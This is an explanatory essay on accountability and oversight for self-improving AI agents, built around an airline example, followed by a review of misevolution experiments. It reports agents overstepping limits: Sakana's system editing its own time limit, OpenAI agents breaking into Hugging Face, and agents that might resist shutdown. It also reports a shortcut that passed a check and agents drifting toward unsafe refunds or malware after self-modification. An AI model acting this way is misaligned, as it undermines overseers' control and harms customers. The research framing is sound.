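# Oversight of self-improving AI agents: how to combine autonomy with accountability

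## Self-improving agents and what accountability means

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions through software tools. A chatbot answers a question about a flight with text, whereas an agent with access to the airline's booking system can look up the reservation, change the date and send the receipt. The agent's core is a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text. The model's output determines each next step. Ordinary software around the model supplies its standing instructions, stores its notes, carries out its commands and sets the order of work. Engineers call this software the harness, though some use "scaffold", the term in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

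Autonomy is how much an agent may do before a person has to decide something. An agent has persistence if it keeps memory, files or goals from one task to the next. Its past work can then change how it behaves later, whereas it would otherwise start every task in the same state. An agent that can also rewrite its own instructions, tools or code can change itself. A self-modification is any change to the model or the harness that the agent makes, or that an automated process makes using the agent's records. After a self-modification, the people in charge are supervising an agent slightly different from the one they tested, and if it does harm, someone has to explain how it came to behave that way.

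*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) gives the example of an airline's AI customer service agent whose logs show it cancelling bookings without asking the customers. An automated process reads the logs, identifies the fault and adds the line "confirm before any cancellation" to the agent's instructions. A second AI model, set up as a judge, approves the line, and it goes live. Hardly anyone would object to the line, but no employee of the airline wrote or approved it, and quite possibly none knows it is there.

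A company that hosts a great many agents has a practical reason to automate such repairs, since it cannot hire enough people to repair each agent by hand. The agent that Wang and Qi studied solved just over half its tasks on a test in which agents serve simulated customers. It failed through ordinary mistakes: a wrong command, a missing confirmation, steps out of order. To fix one of these by hand, someone has to read the logs, find the cause, revise the agent, check the revision and release it.

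### What changes, and by what rule

Researchers describe the process with a little notation. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, treat an agent as four changeable components, θ = (M, mem, T, W): the model, the memory, the tools and the workflow, meaning the order in which the agent, or a team of agents, does things. When the agent works on a task it leaves a trajectory τ, the alternating sequence of situations it met and actions it took. Afterwards comes feedback r, either from outside (a test passes, a customer leaves a rating) or from the agent's own assessment of its work. An update rule f turns these three things into a new agent:

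θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

The new agent takes the next task, which produces a new trajectory and new feedback, and the rule runs again. In the airline case, θ is the agent as the airline installed it, τ is the log of a conversation that ended in an unwanted cancellation, r is the evidence that this was a failure, and θ′ is the same agent with one more line of instructions.

Each component can change in ordinary ways. The model changes when a company retrains it on last month's successful customer conversations and it learns both the good and bad habits in them. For memory, Shao and colleagues describe a service agent that starts offering refunds nobody requested after storing many cases in which a refund came before a good rating. Their example for tools is an agent that saves a useful piece of code from a public repository, but the code has a hidden flaw that leaks data. A workflow can change when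 an automatic search for efficiency removes a checking step because the check seldom altered the result. Wang and Qi divide the agent differently, into the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), the system prompt (the standing instructions), the tool definitions and the skills. In their division, the airline's new line is a change to the system prompt.

The designer of an update rule normally tries to maximise a score summed over all the tasks the agent meets. That score usually measures performance, and it does not reflect whether anyone authorised a change unless the designer includes authorisation in it.

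*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write software, adds a step where updates could be authorised. In its version, the update rule only proposes a new configuration, which replaces the old one if it is accepted. An admission gate is a check outside the agent that decides whether to accept the proposal, and the verifier is the program, AI model or person whose verdict the gate relies on. In the airline example, the verifier is the AI judge.

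The survey also distinguishes changes to the agent from changes to what it produces. A coding agent that repairs a faulty program has itself changed only if it keeps something from the repair and uses it in later work. Zhou and colleagues go further and reserve the name "self-evolving" for agents whose retained changes demonstrably improve them. For accountability, their ordering of changes by depth matters more than this condition, since a change for the worse needs explaining at least as much as an improvement. A stored note or a new tool is often easy to find and edit. A change to the workflow can affect more decisions, and a change to the model's weights can affect nearly all of them, which makes it harder to trace a given behaviour to its cause or to reverse it.

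Anyone running a self-improving agent has to decide what may change and who may propose, approve, carry out, interrupt or revoke a change. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the first the modification boundary and the second the control boundary. An airline could let its agent's instructions change freely while keeping the weights frozen, without having decided who can veto a new instruction. If the update rule can also be revised, the airline could approve the current rule and still know little about the changes a revised rule will produce.

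### Three scales of self-improvement

"Self-improvement" covers activities of very different scale. At the smallest scale, one deployed agent edits its own notes and instructions. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a design in which the agent writes a lasting update to its own behaviour, and separate software uses measured evidence to decide whether to keep it. The model's weights never change. The agent's operator can, in principle, open the file and read the changes.

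On a larger scale, a platform can repair the agents it hosts. Wang and Qi built one such platform at the software company Uniphore. It collects the agents' logs and sorts the failures by type. For each failure, it rewrites the prompt, corrects a tool definition, updates a skill or retrains a small model, and evaluates the result before release. The agent takes no part in its own revision. In the airline example, which is also of this kind, the airline answers to its passengers, but the process that edits the agent may belong to a supplier.

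At the largest scale, AI systems do the research that produces their successors. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and creating a better AI system, which in turn creates a better one, and so on. The idea dates from the mid-1960s, when I. J. Good wrote that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". In 1987 Jürgen Schmidhuber described mechanisms by which a program generates and evaluates altered versions of itself. A later design, the Gödel machine, would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite would help. Current systems keep a change because it did well on tests, without requiring proof, so the strength of the evidence depends on the quality of the tests.

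How close current practice comes to the full idea depends partly on how it is defined. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company now has an "automated research intern". A person directs this system and gives it clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a trained researcher days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Conitzer tried something far more modest as an ordinary user. Given one general request, a commercial AI system trained a small language model from scratch without further help. Given a second request, it tested a range of improvements to the model. The model was poor, as expected with so little computing power, but Conitzer did not have to do any of the work.

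Conitzer asks whether the name still fits if people do some of the steps, and observes that AI already speeds up model-building with people still involved. The case is harder when AI does everything and people only approve each step. At some point they may stop following what is going on and let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. Conitzer compares them to a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, people's approval of an advanced AI system's plans for a still more advanced one could easily become a formality.

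### Accountability as a relation

In ordinary talk "accountability" can mean almost anything good about an institution. Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration who was writing about the European Union, complained that the word resembled "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and proposed a narrower meaning. For Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor is a person or an organisation. The forum is whoever the actor must answer to, such as a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. Seven conditions make up the definition:

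1. there is a relation between an actor and a forum;
2. the actor is under an obligation, formal or informal;
3. the obligation is to explain and justify;
4. what the actor explains is the actor's own conduct;
5. the forum can ask questions;
6. the forum can pass judgement;
7. the actor may face consequences.

In practice, accountability has three stages: the actor informs the forum, the forum questions the actor, and the forum judges. Suppose the automated process had instead written "cancel duplicate bookings at once", and a family lost their seats because two of them share a name. When a regulator asks what happened, the airline has to produce the log of the cancellation, the edit that led to it and the AI judge's verdict on that edit. The regulator can then ask why the airline trusted an AI judge with this kind of change, decide whether the answer is good enough, and fine the airline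 or order it to switch the process off. If the airline kept no record of the edit, the inquiry can't get past the first stage.

Bovens insists on the last of the seven conditions, that consequences must be possible, although other scholars thought reporting and debate were enough. The possibility of consequences, even if nobody imposes any, separates being held to account from merely handing over information. He deliberately avoids the word "sanction" because many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress, and consequences may include bad publicity, a resignation, a veto or a reward. The forum doesn't have to impose them itself. For example, an audit office can expose waste and leave it to parliament to act.

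Under this definition, transparency is not enough for accountability. An airline that published every automatic edit on its website would be transparent, and a forum would find the list useful, but no particular body would have to examine it and the airline would not have to answer anyone's questions. The agent can't be the actor in this definition, even if it can generate a fluent account of why it cancelled a booking, because it has no money or career to lose. The actor has to be a person or organisation behind it. It may be unfair to blame any of them for a change that nobody wrote, a problem philosophers call the responsibility gap.

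Accountability is distinct from oversight, which is people's ability to watch, direct, stop and correct an agent. Either can exist without the other. An engineer may be able to shut an agent down at any moment but answer to no one for failing to do so. A company may have to answer in court for conduct that none of its staff could have stopped in time.

Responsibility concerns whether an outcome is properly someone's doing or duty. Several languages, including French and German, have no separate word for accountability, which may explain some of the confusion between the two. The difference shows when a supervisor did everything right. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) discusses the philosopher David Shoemaker's view that people are answerable for a harm only if it reflects their judgement, so a faultless supervisor would have nothing to answer for. Under Bovens's definition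 of accountability, a regulator could still summon that supervisor, hear the explanation and find no fault.

Liability is a narrower concept, a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. It is one of the consequences an actor may face, and an actor can be held liable while giving hardly any account of its conduct. For example, an insurer might settle the family's claim without anyone ever finding out which edit caused the seats to be cancelled.

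### Before, during and after

People can approve each of an agent's actions before it happens, watch the agent while it works and step in, or review the record afterwards. If the agent is self-improving, people need to supervise both its actions (cancel this booking) and changes to the agent (add this line). The added line has the customer approve cancellations beforehand, but no human approved the line itself.

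*CARE* (2026), a paper on self-improving customer-service agents, repeats three now-common terms for human involvement in changes to agents. In a human-in-the-loop system, a person reviews every update. In a human-on-the-loop system, the improvement runs automatically while people keep oversight and control over deployment. A closed-loop system runs with no human intervention.

Of the three methods, only prior approval can prevent a bad action altogether, but it makes the agent wait for a person each time. Live monitoring lets the agent run at full speed, but it works only if someone notices the problem and can halt the agent before the damage is done. Later review takes the least time. Reviewers can restore the old instructions, but by then the family's seats may have gone to other passengers. Accountability in Bovens's sense happens mostly at this stage, because actors give account after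 the fact, though he adds that expecting to do so also shapes their conduct beforehand. Accountability depends on an audit trail, a hard-to-alter record of what the agent did, what changed in it and who approved the change.

The pressure to drop prior approval grows as agents become able to do more work unaided. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures this ability with the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which it predicts an agent will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for an agent built on GPT-5, a model METR added to its list in August 2025. METR has seen no sign that the horizon's exponential growth is slowing. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Kinniment,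 Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR in November that abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

According to METR, the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent runs by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with clear criteria for success, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work. Even so, an agent can now take on a job that would occupy a skilled person for hours, with about a 50% chance of success, and nothing in the job requires it to check with a person along the way.

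If an airline requires a person to approve every cancellation and every edit to its agent's instructions, the agent will work about as fast as that person can review requests. Removing an approval step saves time, but it also lets decisions take effect without anyone knowing. For example, an automated process might add an instruction for the agent to ask customers for confirmation, then delete it a month later after finding in the logs that customers abandon the conversation when asked.

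## Arguments about who answers for an agent that changes itself

Suppose the airline lets its agent edit its own instructions. After several conversations with customers who have paid twice for the same seat, the agent adds the line "cancel duplicate bookings at once". Three weeks later it cancels the seat of a boy travelling with his father, because the two share a name. Nobody at the airline wrote the line, nor did anyone at the supplier that built the harness or the company that trained the model. The shift supervisor on duty had received an automatic notice that the agent's instructions had changed, one of dozens that week. The family wants to know who will answer for the cancellation.

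### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the best-known argument that nobody may be answerable for an agent that changes itself. He was writing about lift controllers and robot pets, long before agents were built on language models. His argument starts from the premise that people can justly be held responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it. For Matthias, control means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between courses of action in light of them.

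With an ordinary machine, somebody usually has this control. The manufacturer specifies what the machine does and explains it in the manual, and the operator accepts responsibility by switching the machine on. A householder who burns the house down with a candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault, because nobody expects a candle to do that.

Both the manufacturer and the operator lose control of a machine that keeps learning while in use. Matthias imagines a lift system that adjusts its own settings to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The settings that caused the wait did not exist when the manufacturer sold the lift. The manufacturer also could not have removed the fault beforehand, because the system learns by trial and error and its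 designers have to allow some errors. They may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach a minimum, but they cannot use that proof to predict a particular long wait.

The operator can't always supervise the machine either. Some machines work too fast for anyone to follow, and others exist because no expert is available. One of Matthias's examples is software that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without an experienced pathologist. Requiring a pathologist to check each such machine would remove the reason for using it. Matthias concludes that no one has enough control over some harms to be justly held responsible for them. He expects this responsibility gap to widen because he doesn't expect society to give the machines up.

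Societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the costs of harms that are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm, when each radio signal takes 20 minutes to arrive, no one blames the technician and the public bears the loss.

Matthias's argument fits the airline's agent imperfectly. It fits in that everyone involved had finished their work before the line existed. However, Matthias distinguishes systems that store what they have learned as explicit statements, which people can inspect and correct, from neural networks, whose contents people can only infer from behaviour. The agent's model is a neural network, but the line it wrote is five words of English in a file. For three weeks anyone with access could have read and deleted it, whereas the lift manufacturer could not have inspected or corrected what its system had learned in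 this way. If the agent had changed its model's weights instead, Matthias's argument would apply almost fully.

### What people did decide

The usual reply is that people made all the decisions that mattered. If an agent deletes a live database, Medsker and Virmani (2026) point out in *The accountability vacuum*, a person defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its deployment. They partly blame the word "autonomous" for obscuring this. Engineers call a system autonomous if it carries out operations without a prompt at each step. Philosophers who follow Kant use the word for a being that can govern itself by principles it has thought about and endorsed. Current AI systems are autonomous only in the engineers' sense. When a company explains a failure by its system's "autonomous behaviour", it uses the word in the philosophers' sense and avoids naming anyone responsible.

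The same goes for the airline. People gave the agent permission to write to its own instruction file, let new lines take effect without approval, and chose the score by which the agent judges its work. If the score rewards short conversations, a rule that cancels bookings without asking is unsurprising. Tech Policy Press' *Where Is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI* argues similarly that many troubling outcomes in public agencies come from systems that work exactly as designed, and that officials who review only the outputs never see the choices behind them.

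This reply mostly addresses a different question from Matthias's. He asks who is to blame for the executive's half-hour wait, while Medsker and Virmani ask who is to blame for installing a lift that could cause one. In a footnote Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, although he adds that there may have been no safer kind to sell. He also thinks it doesn't help in assigning responsibility to know that 97% of lifts run close to their optimum, because that is no guarantee against errors. That seems right for a single wait, but a regulator judging the decision to install the system would ask about the error rate. The airline could likewise have known, without predicting the line about duplicates, that an agent free to write its own instructions would sometimes write a bad one.

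A smaller gap remains if the airline had good reasons for the permission, tested the agent properly and warned its customers, and the boy lost his seat anyway. Perhaps nobody deserves blame in that case, though the airline could still owe an explanation.

The reply also has a weakness, because it applies to every harm a machine does. Any such harm can be traced back far enough to reach some human choice, so "people chose this" doesn't establish who should have to defend which choices.

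### Delegated discretion

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) offers a way to identify the choices that matter. People have long delegated actions to machines, such as route-finding to a navigation app. With an agent, they also delegate discretion, the judgement about how to do the job. The user supplies a goal, the model turns it into a plan, and software carries out the plan. The agent can drift from what the user wanted during planning or execution.

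Passi and Singh saw this in a computational biology laboratory that was testing coding agents. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory let the agent choose its method. The agent should have computed averages for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer was within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The lead researcher found the shortcut only by retracing the agent's steps, and called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

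An agent that is free to choose how it does a task can also try to change the limits placed on it. In 2024 the company Sakana AI tested a system for automating research and limited how long its experiments could run. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

An agent that writes its own standing instructions has broader discretion than a clerk, whose misjudgment of one booking harms one customer, because each instruction the agent adds governs every later booking. Whoever granted that power is answerable for every use of it, including those nobody imagined. Singh (2026) draws this conclusion in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* from the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face, arguing that the companies that build and deploy agents remain responsible for maintaining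 the limits on their activity even if nobody anticipated what the agents would do.

The airline could try to shrink the discretion by writing more detailed instructions. The biologists argued about the same question of how much detail to give. An agent with sparse instructions has to make its own assumptions, some of them wrong, but a scientist who writes very full ones has already done much of the work. Passi and Singh infer that some failure is normal wherever people delegate discretion, so they want the people in charge to decide before the agent starts which errors are tolerable, which records to keep and who will spend time on repairs. They say that builders must make an agent's work easy to inspect and steer. The organisations that deploy it must say who may halt it, give those people time and training, and secure access to the logs before anything goes wrong.

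### Many hands, and the nearest pair

Dividing the duties this way lets each party blame another, though the division is sensible in principle. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this in 1980 as the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, and *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies it to AI agents. In the airline's case, the model developer can say that it never saw a booking system, the supplier can say that self-editing was optional, and the airline can say that it relied on the supplier's tests. All three statements may be true. Kolt also cites research suggesting that companies in AI supply chains may create this confusion on purpose.

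*Agentic Accountability* (Bahidika, 2026) proposes dividing responsibility in proportion to control. Developers would answer for failures they could foresee, deployers for how they set the agent up, and users for the goals they gave it. Harm that nobody could have foreseen would fall to whoever can best insure against it, usually the deployer. In one example, a shop's agent that is allowed to issue small refunds misreads an ambiguous request and pays a customer who wasn't entitled to the money. The shop is mainly responsible, because it set the limit and the approval rules. The developer has a smaller share, because misreading ambiguous language is a known weakness, and the customer has none.

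This rule lets a company reduce its share of responsibility by controlling its agent less. An airline that stopped approving its agent's edits would have less to answer for than one that read them all. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver on the same danger in agency law, where people who control their agents loosely may escape liability for them. Kolt's own test is based on each party's ability to prevent the harm beforehand and its resources to put things right afterwards. This avoids most of the problem, because it also counts control that a company could have kept but gave up. Bahidika rules out the worst case by listing changes to an agent's own oversight settings among the things an agent should never do alone.

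Under either proposal, the airline bears most of the responsibility for the boy's seat, since it switched self-editing on and could have required a confirmation before each cancellation. In practice, the supervisor may get the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examined several high-profile accidents involving automated systems, and their press coverage, and found a pattern in which responsibility fell on a person who had limited control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to a summary by the ethnographers' organisation EPIC. This can happen by accident or by design.

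The supervisor fits the description. After the complaint, the airline can truthfully report that a trained employee was overseeing the agent and had received notice of the change. Passi and Singh find the same arrangement in how companies sell agents. When OpenAI launched an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it assured users that "you're always in control". But people can step in usefully only if they know what the agent can and can't do, can see what it is doing, and have a way to redirect it. The supervisor had only a stop button and a list of notices. Medsker and Virmani add that supposedly autonomous systems often depend on junior staff who correct the systems' mistakes out of sight and may then be exposed to liability.

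The nearest person can still deserve blame. The supervisor would have deserved it, for example, if the airline had provided an hour a day to read the agent's edits and the power to reject them, and the supervisor had approved every edit without reading it.

### The airline as principal

Economists and lawyers have long studied what happens when one party, the principal, hands work to another, the agent, and can't watch all of it, as when employers rely on employees or shareholders on directors. Kolt uses their theory to analyze AI agents but doesn't claim that it applies to them as law. The Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American common law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

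One problem Kolt takes from this literature is hidden information. An employer knows less than a job applicant about the applicant's abilities, and later knows less than the employee about how the work went. The law therefore requires human agents to tell their principals whatever matters to the job. It can't easily impose the same duty on an AI agent, because researchers don't yet know how to establish what such a system "knows" or whether it reports this accurately. Even when all the information is available, it can be impractical to check. Passi and Singh describe five cooperating agents that had to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and a user who wanted to check the answer would have had to read 7,230 words.

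The problem of discretion arises because instructions are always incomplete. Kolt gives the example of an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instructions don't specify what it may sell, to whom or by what methods. A human agent has to interpret such instructions as the principal would reasonably want, and sometimes has to ask. A clerk who noticed two passengers with the same name on one flight could telephone the family. The airline's agent removed its chance to ask when it wrote "at once" into its own instructions.

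Loyalty is the duty to put the principal's interests first. Human agents who break it mostly do so out of self-interest, and Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence of anything similar in AI agents. The more immediate worry is that an agent will serve the company that built it at the expense of the person using it. Even perfect loyalty would not have helped in the airline's case, because the agent's principal was the airline, not the boy, and an agent devoted to the airline's targets could have written the same line. Kolt therefore wants agents to take account of people other than their users.

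The law also restricts delegation. A human agent may appoint a substitute only if the principal has consented, or in an emergency when the principal is out of reach. Kolt discusses this rule for AI agents that create other agents, but it also suits self-modification. An agent that rewrites its instructions leaves later bookings to a version of itself that the airline never appointed. The airline consented in general terms when it switched on self-editing, but it had no particular change to consider at that point.

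The standard remedies carry over to software unevenly. Incentives barely carry over, because a bonus relies on a desire for money, which an AI agent lacks by default. Programming the agent to want money would create the conflict of interest that the bonus was supposed to cure. Many of an agent's failures also come from lack of competence, and the airline's agent would not have learned from a reward that fathers and sons can share a name. The warning about badly designed rewards does carry over, because agents tend to achieve the goals that people can measure and neglect those that people can't. The airline should therefore choose its agent's score as carefully as it would a manager's bonus scheme.

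Monitoring transfers better to AI agents, and in some respects it works better on them than on people. An agent can automatically record everything it does, and researchers can run experiments on it that they could never run on an employee. But it may act too fast, in too many places at once, or too strangely for people to keep up. Kolt also cites three law professors, Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who see something close to a contradiction in asking people to check systems meant to outperform people. Other AI systems could monitor the agent, but they may fail in the same ways. And since monitoring only finds problems, someone else has to fix them or impose penalties.

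Dismissal is the sanction that applies best to an AI agent. The airline can switch the agent off or restore its old instructions, although this becomes expensive once the business depends on the agent, and Kolt takes seriously the possibility that a capable agent would resist. Fines, prison and disgrace work only on the people and companies behind the agent, so penalties meant to deter bad self-modifications have to target them.

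### Whether to build fully autonomous agents

If nobody can punish an agent and few people can follow what it does, another option is not to build it. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) defend this position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They place AI systems on a scale of five levels. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the surrounding program does next. At the next three, the model chooses between branches of the program, then picks tools, then decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, which they call fully autonomous, it can write and run new code beyond the constraints people have set.

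They reviewed research and product descriptions and sorted the claimed benefits and harms under fourteen values, including accuracy and truthfulness. More autonomy can make an agent more helpful and efficient, but it also increases risks to privacy, safety and security. They draw the line at the top level mainly because below it, developers decide what code an agent can use and can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can open routes the developers never thought of. They recall a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching and people discovered the error by comparing warning systems. They see many foreseeable harms in full autonomy and no clear benefit, and they recommend agents that leave people some control.

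Mitchell and colleagues also consider the case for full autonomy. Some researchers think fully autonomous systems would teach us about human intelligence or compensate for human irrationality, and others hope a general AI could help with hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that even a general AI should remain under some human control, so its benefits don't depend on full autonomy.

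This is a reasoned judgement from the literature, without any measurement of how often agents at each level cause harm, and much depends on how one reads the definition. The table that sets out the scale puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the top. Read literally, that would rule out the coding agents in Passi and Singh's laboratory, which routinely write and run code. The definition in the text is narrower and would allow them as long as the constraints hold, so it matters who sets the constraints and whether the agent can change them. The airline's agent is an awkward case for both definitions. It writes no code and sits one level below the top, but one sentence in its instructions changed its conduct as much as a new program could have.

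Others think an agent can earn autonomy. AutoGPT's developers had the early agent, released in 2023, ask for the user's consent before certain actions, and planned to require consent for fewer and fewer actions as the project progressed. Employers treat new staff similarly. Matthias's point about the pathologist is a good argument for this approach, since an agent that always needs an expert to supervise it saves nobody any work.

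Self-modification makes earned autonomy harder to defend. Suppose the airline let the agent cancel seats unaided because it had handled 50,000 bookings without a serious mistake. The agent earned that record under its old instructions. The airline also promotes clerks, who change on the job too, but a clerk can lose the job and does not change overnight for every customer at once. A good record may also weaken supervision. Passi and Singh warn that people become complacent about agents that are nearly always right, which makes the rare failure harder to catch. Defenders of earned autonomy can reply that the permission should belong to one version of the agent, so that every edit starts a new period of probation. That answers the objection, but it slows the improvement that made self-editing attractive.

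### Who ought to answer, and whether they can

The arguments lead to much the same conclusion about who should answer for the boy's seat. The airline should have to explain why it let the agent write its own instructions and what it did to catch bad ones. The supplier should explain why its harness put new instructions into effect without a check, and the model's developer should answer for weaknesses it knew about. The supervisor should account for whatever they had the time and authority to do, which may have been very little.

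Argument can't establish whether they would be able to. The airline's log might show the new line but no reason for it. If the airline asked the agent for a reason, the answer might be fluent but false; Passi and Singh warn that such after-the-fact explanations are often inaccurate or incomplete. A supervisor with enough time and full authority might still find "cancel duplicate bookings at once" sensible. Argument also can't establish how often an agent left to edit itself would write such a line.

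## Experiments on agents that change themselves

Researchers usually test how self-modification affects safety by testing an agent twice. They give it a set of harmful requests and count how many it refuses. Then they let it work on ordinary tasks and update itself, with nobody trying to corrupt it, and repeat the requests. The airline could do the same by checking whether its agent still refuses to give one passenger's details to another after a month of bookings.

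Shao and colleagues coined the term "misevolution" for self-modification that departs from what the designers intended and has undesirable or harmful results. Their experiments, published in September 2025, examined changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow in turn. An agent that learns from its own work produces its own learning material, so nobody screens that material the way a company can screen data before retraining a model.

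### Misevolution, component by component

In a self-training method called Absolute Zero, a model sets itself programming problems and solves them. A program runs the code to check the answers, and the model trains on the results. Shao and colleagues compared models before and after this kind of training, and every one gave fewer safe answers afterwards, although the training material contained nothing explicitly harmful. In two models that they measured every ten steps over 200 steps, safety declined gradually. They also tested an agent that learns to operate a computer by practising on the steps where it recently failed. After training, it carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused, and it clicked on phishing pages that it had previously avoided.

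The memory experiment did not change the model's weights. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model from Alibaba, worked through 50 real software problems in three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then gave it 160 requests to write malicious software. The agent refused 159 of them (99.4%) without the strategies and 87 (54.4%) with the strategies in its prompt. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the agent carried out, rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of the requests made with the strategies, the agent neither refused nor succeeded, for example because its code was incomplete. The drop in refusals therefore overstates the increase in working malware, but a company relying on those refusals would still have lost nearly half of them because of strategies the agent learned from routine work.

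Another memory test looked at agents that learn to please. In 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, seven models received a history of past cases with their ratings, followed by a new query. No model gave an unsafe reply without the history, but the average rate of unsafe replies was 71.8% with it. In one medical case, the agent reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. Because the researchers wrote the histories, the figure measures how readily a model copies a bad pattern from its memory, not how often such a pattern forms.

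In a simulation of 100 customer conversations, the pattern formed by itself. The agent's safety scores stayed steady until round 60 and then collapsed. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then treated refunds as a way to earn ratings. A monthly spot check might catch the slow decline of the self-trained models but could easily miss a change that follows from one conversation.

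The researchers tested how agents reuse their own tools with 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task might be to unpack an archive into a folder, and the agent could write and save a small program to do it. The second would be to unpack another archive, which might contain a file path designed to overwrite system files. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. Sometimes the saved program was flawed, and sometimes it was sound but the agent skipped a check when using it. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to strip names and telephone numbers from customer records and later used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

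Agents can also take in tools from outside. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular projects from GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and asked agents to turn them into tools. The best of six models refused 7.28% of the 371 samples. Because the code was planted, this experiment tests vigilance against attackers and isn't evidence of unprovoked change.

The workflow experiment used software that searches for the most effective order of steps. After 20 rounds of search on programming exercises, the best workflow wrote three answers independently and combined them into one. The agent's refusal rate on 160 malware requests fell from 36.3%, which was already low, to 5.6%. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a malware request can be the most harmful one. Few reviewers would have objected to a proposal to write three answers and combine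 them.

### Remedies that partly worked

Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies for most of these problems. They told agents with memories to treat past experience as a reference and to decide each case independently. In the workflow, they added a safety reminder to the combining step. The table gives the results for cases where they measured all three stages.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After self-modification | With the remedy |
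|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (coding agent) | Malware requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory (written histories) | Unsafe replies | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Malware requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training. Asking agents to assess outside code before adopting it had a much larger effect. It raised one model's refusals of malicious code from 7.28% to 69.0%, though the model still accepted almost a third of the malicious samples. The researchers also recommend scanning each new tool for flaws and having a second model check it before reuse, but they did not test either measure.

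Most of these remedies are a sentence or two in a prompt. They are easy to add, but an agent that can rewrite its own instructions could remove them in a later update.

### Why harmless work makes an agent less careful

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers the best explanation so far of why lessons about fixing software would make an agent more willing to write malware. The researchers let agents built on seven models gather experience only from harmless tasks, on websites and in a simulated household, and then tested them on harmful ones. The models' weights stayed fixed. The agents only stored lessons and retrieved the three most relevant ones for each new task.

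One hazardous household task was to pour water from a mug onto an alarm clock and turn the clock on. One of the lessons the agent retrieved from memory was to focus on the main goal and avoid unnecessary distractions. That advice is useful for harmless tasks such as making coffee, but here it pushes the agent towards turning on a wet electrical appliance. Harmless tasks give an agent thousands of examples of how to continue and hardly any of when to stop, so most of the lessons it stores favour acting.

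Attack success rose for every model on all three sets of tests. On 100 harmful tasks in a web browser, it rose from 37 to 50 for GPT-4o and from 17 to 23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a broader set of 657 web cases, the increases ranged from about 2 to 7 percentage points.

A longer prompt can itself make a model less reliable, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the retrieved lessons with equally long but uninformative text added to the instructions. With this padding, GPT-4o carried out 38 of the 100 browser tasks, compared with 37 originally and 51 with lessons from continuous learning. The content of the lessons was evidently responsible for the increase. Retrieving more lessons at a time worsened the effect.

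Part of the effect is an increase in skill. Three annotators examined cases that had turned from safe to unsafe and found some in which the agent had previously failed only because it got the format of its answer wrong, which the lessons then corrected. These cases made up between 18% and 39% of the household reversals, depending on the model, and a smaller share of the browser ones. In these cases, the agent became more dangerous because it could now complete a harmful task it had already been willing to attempt.

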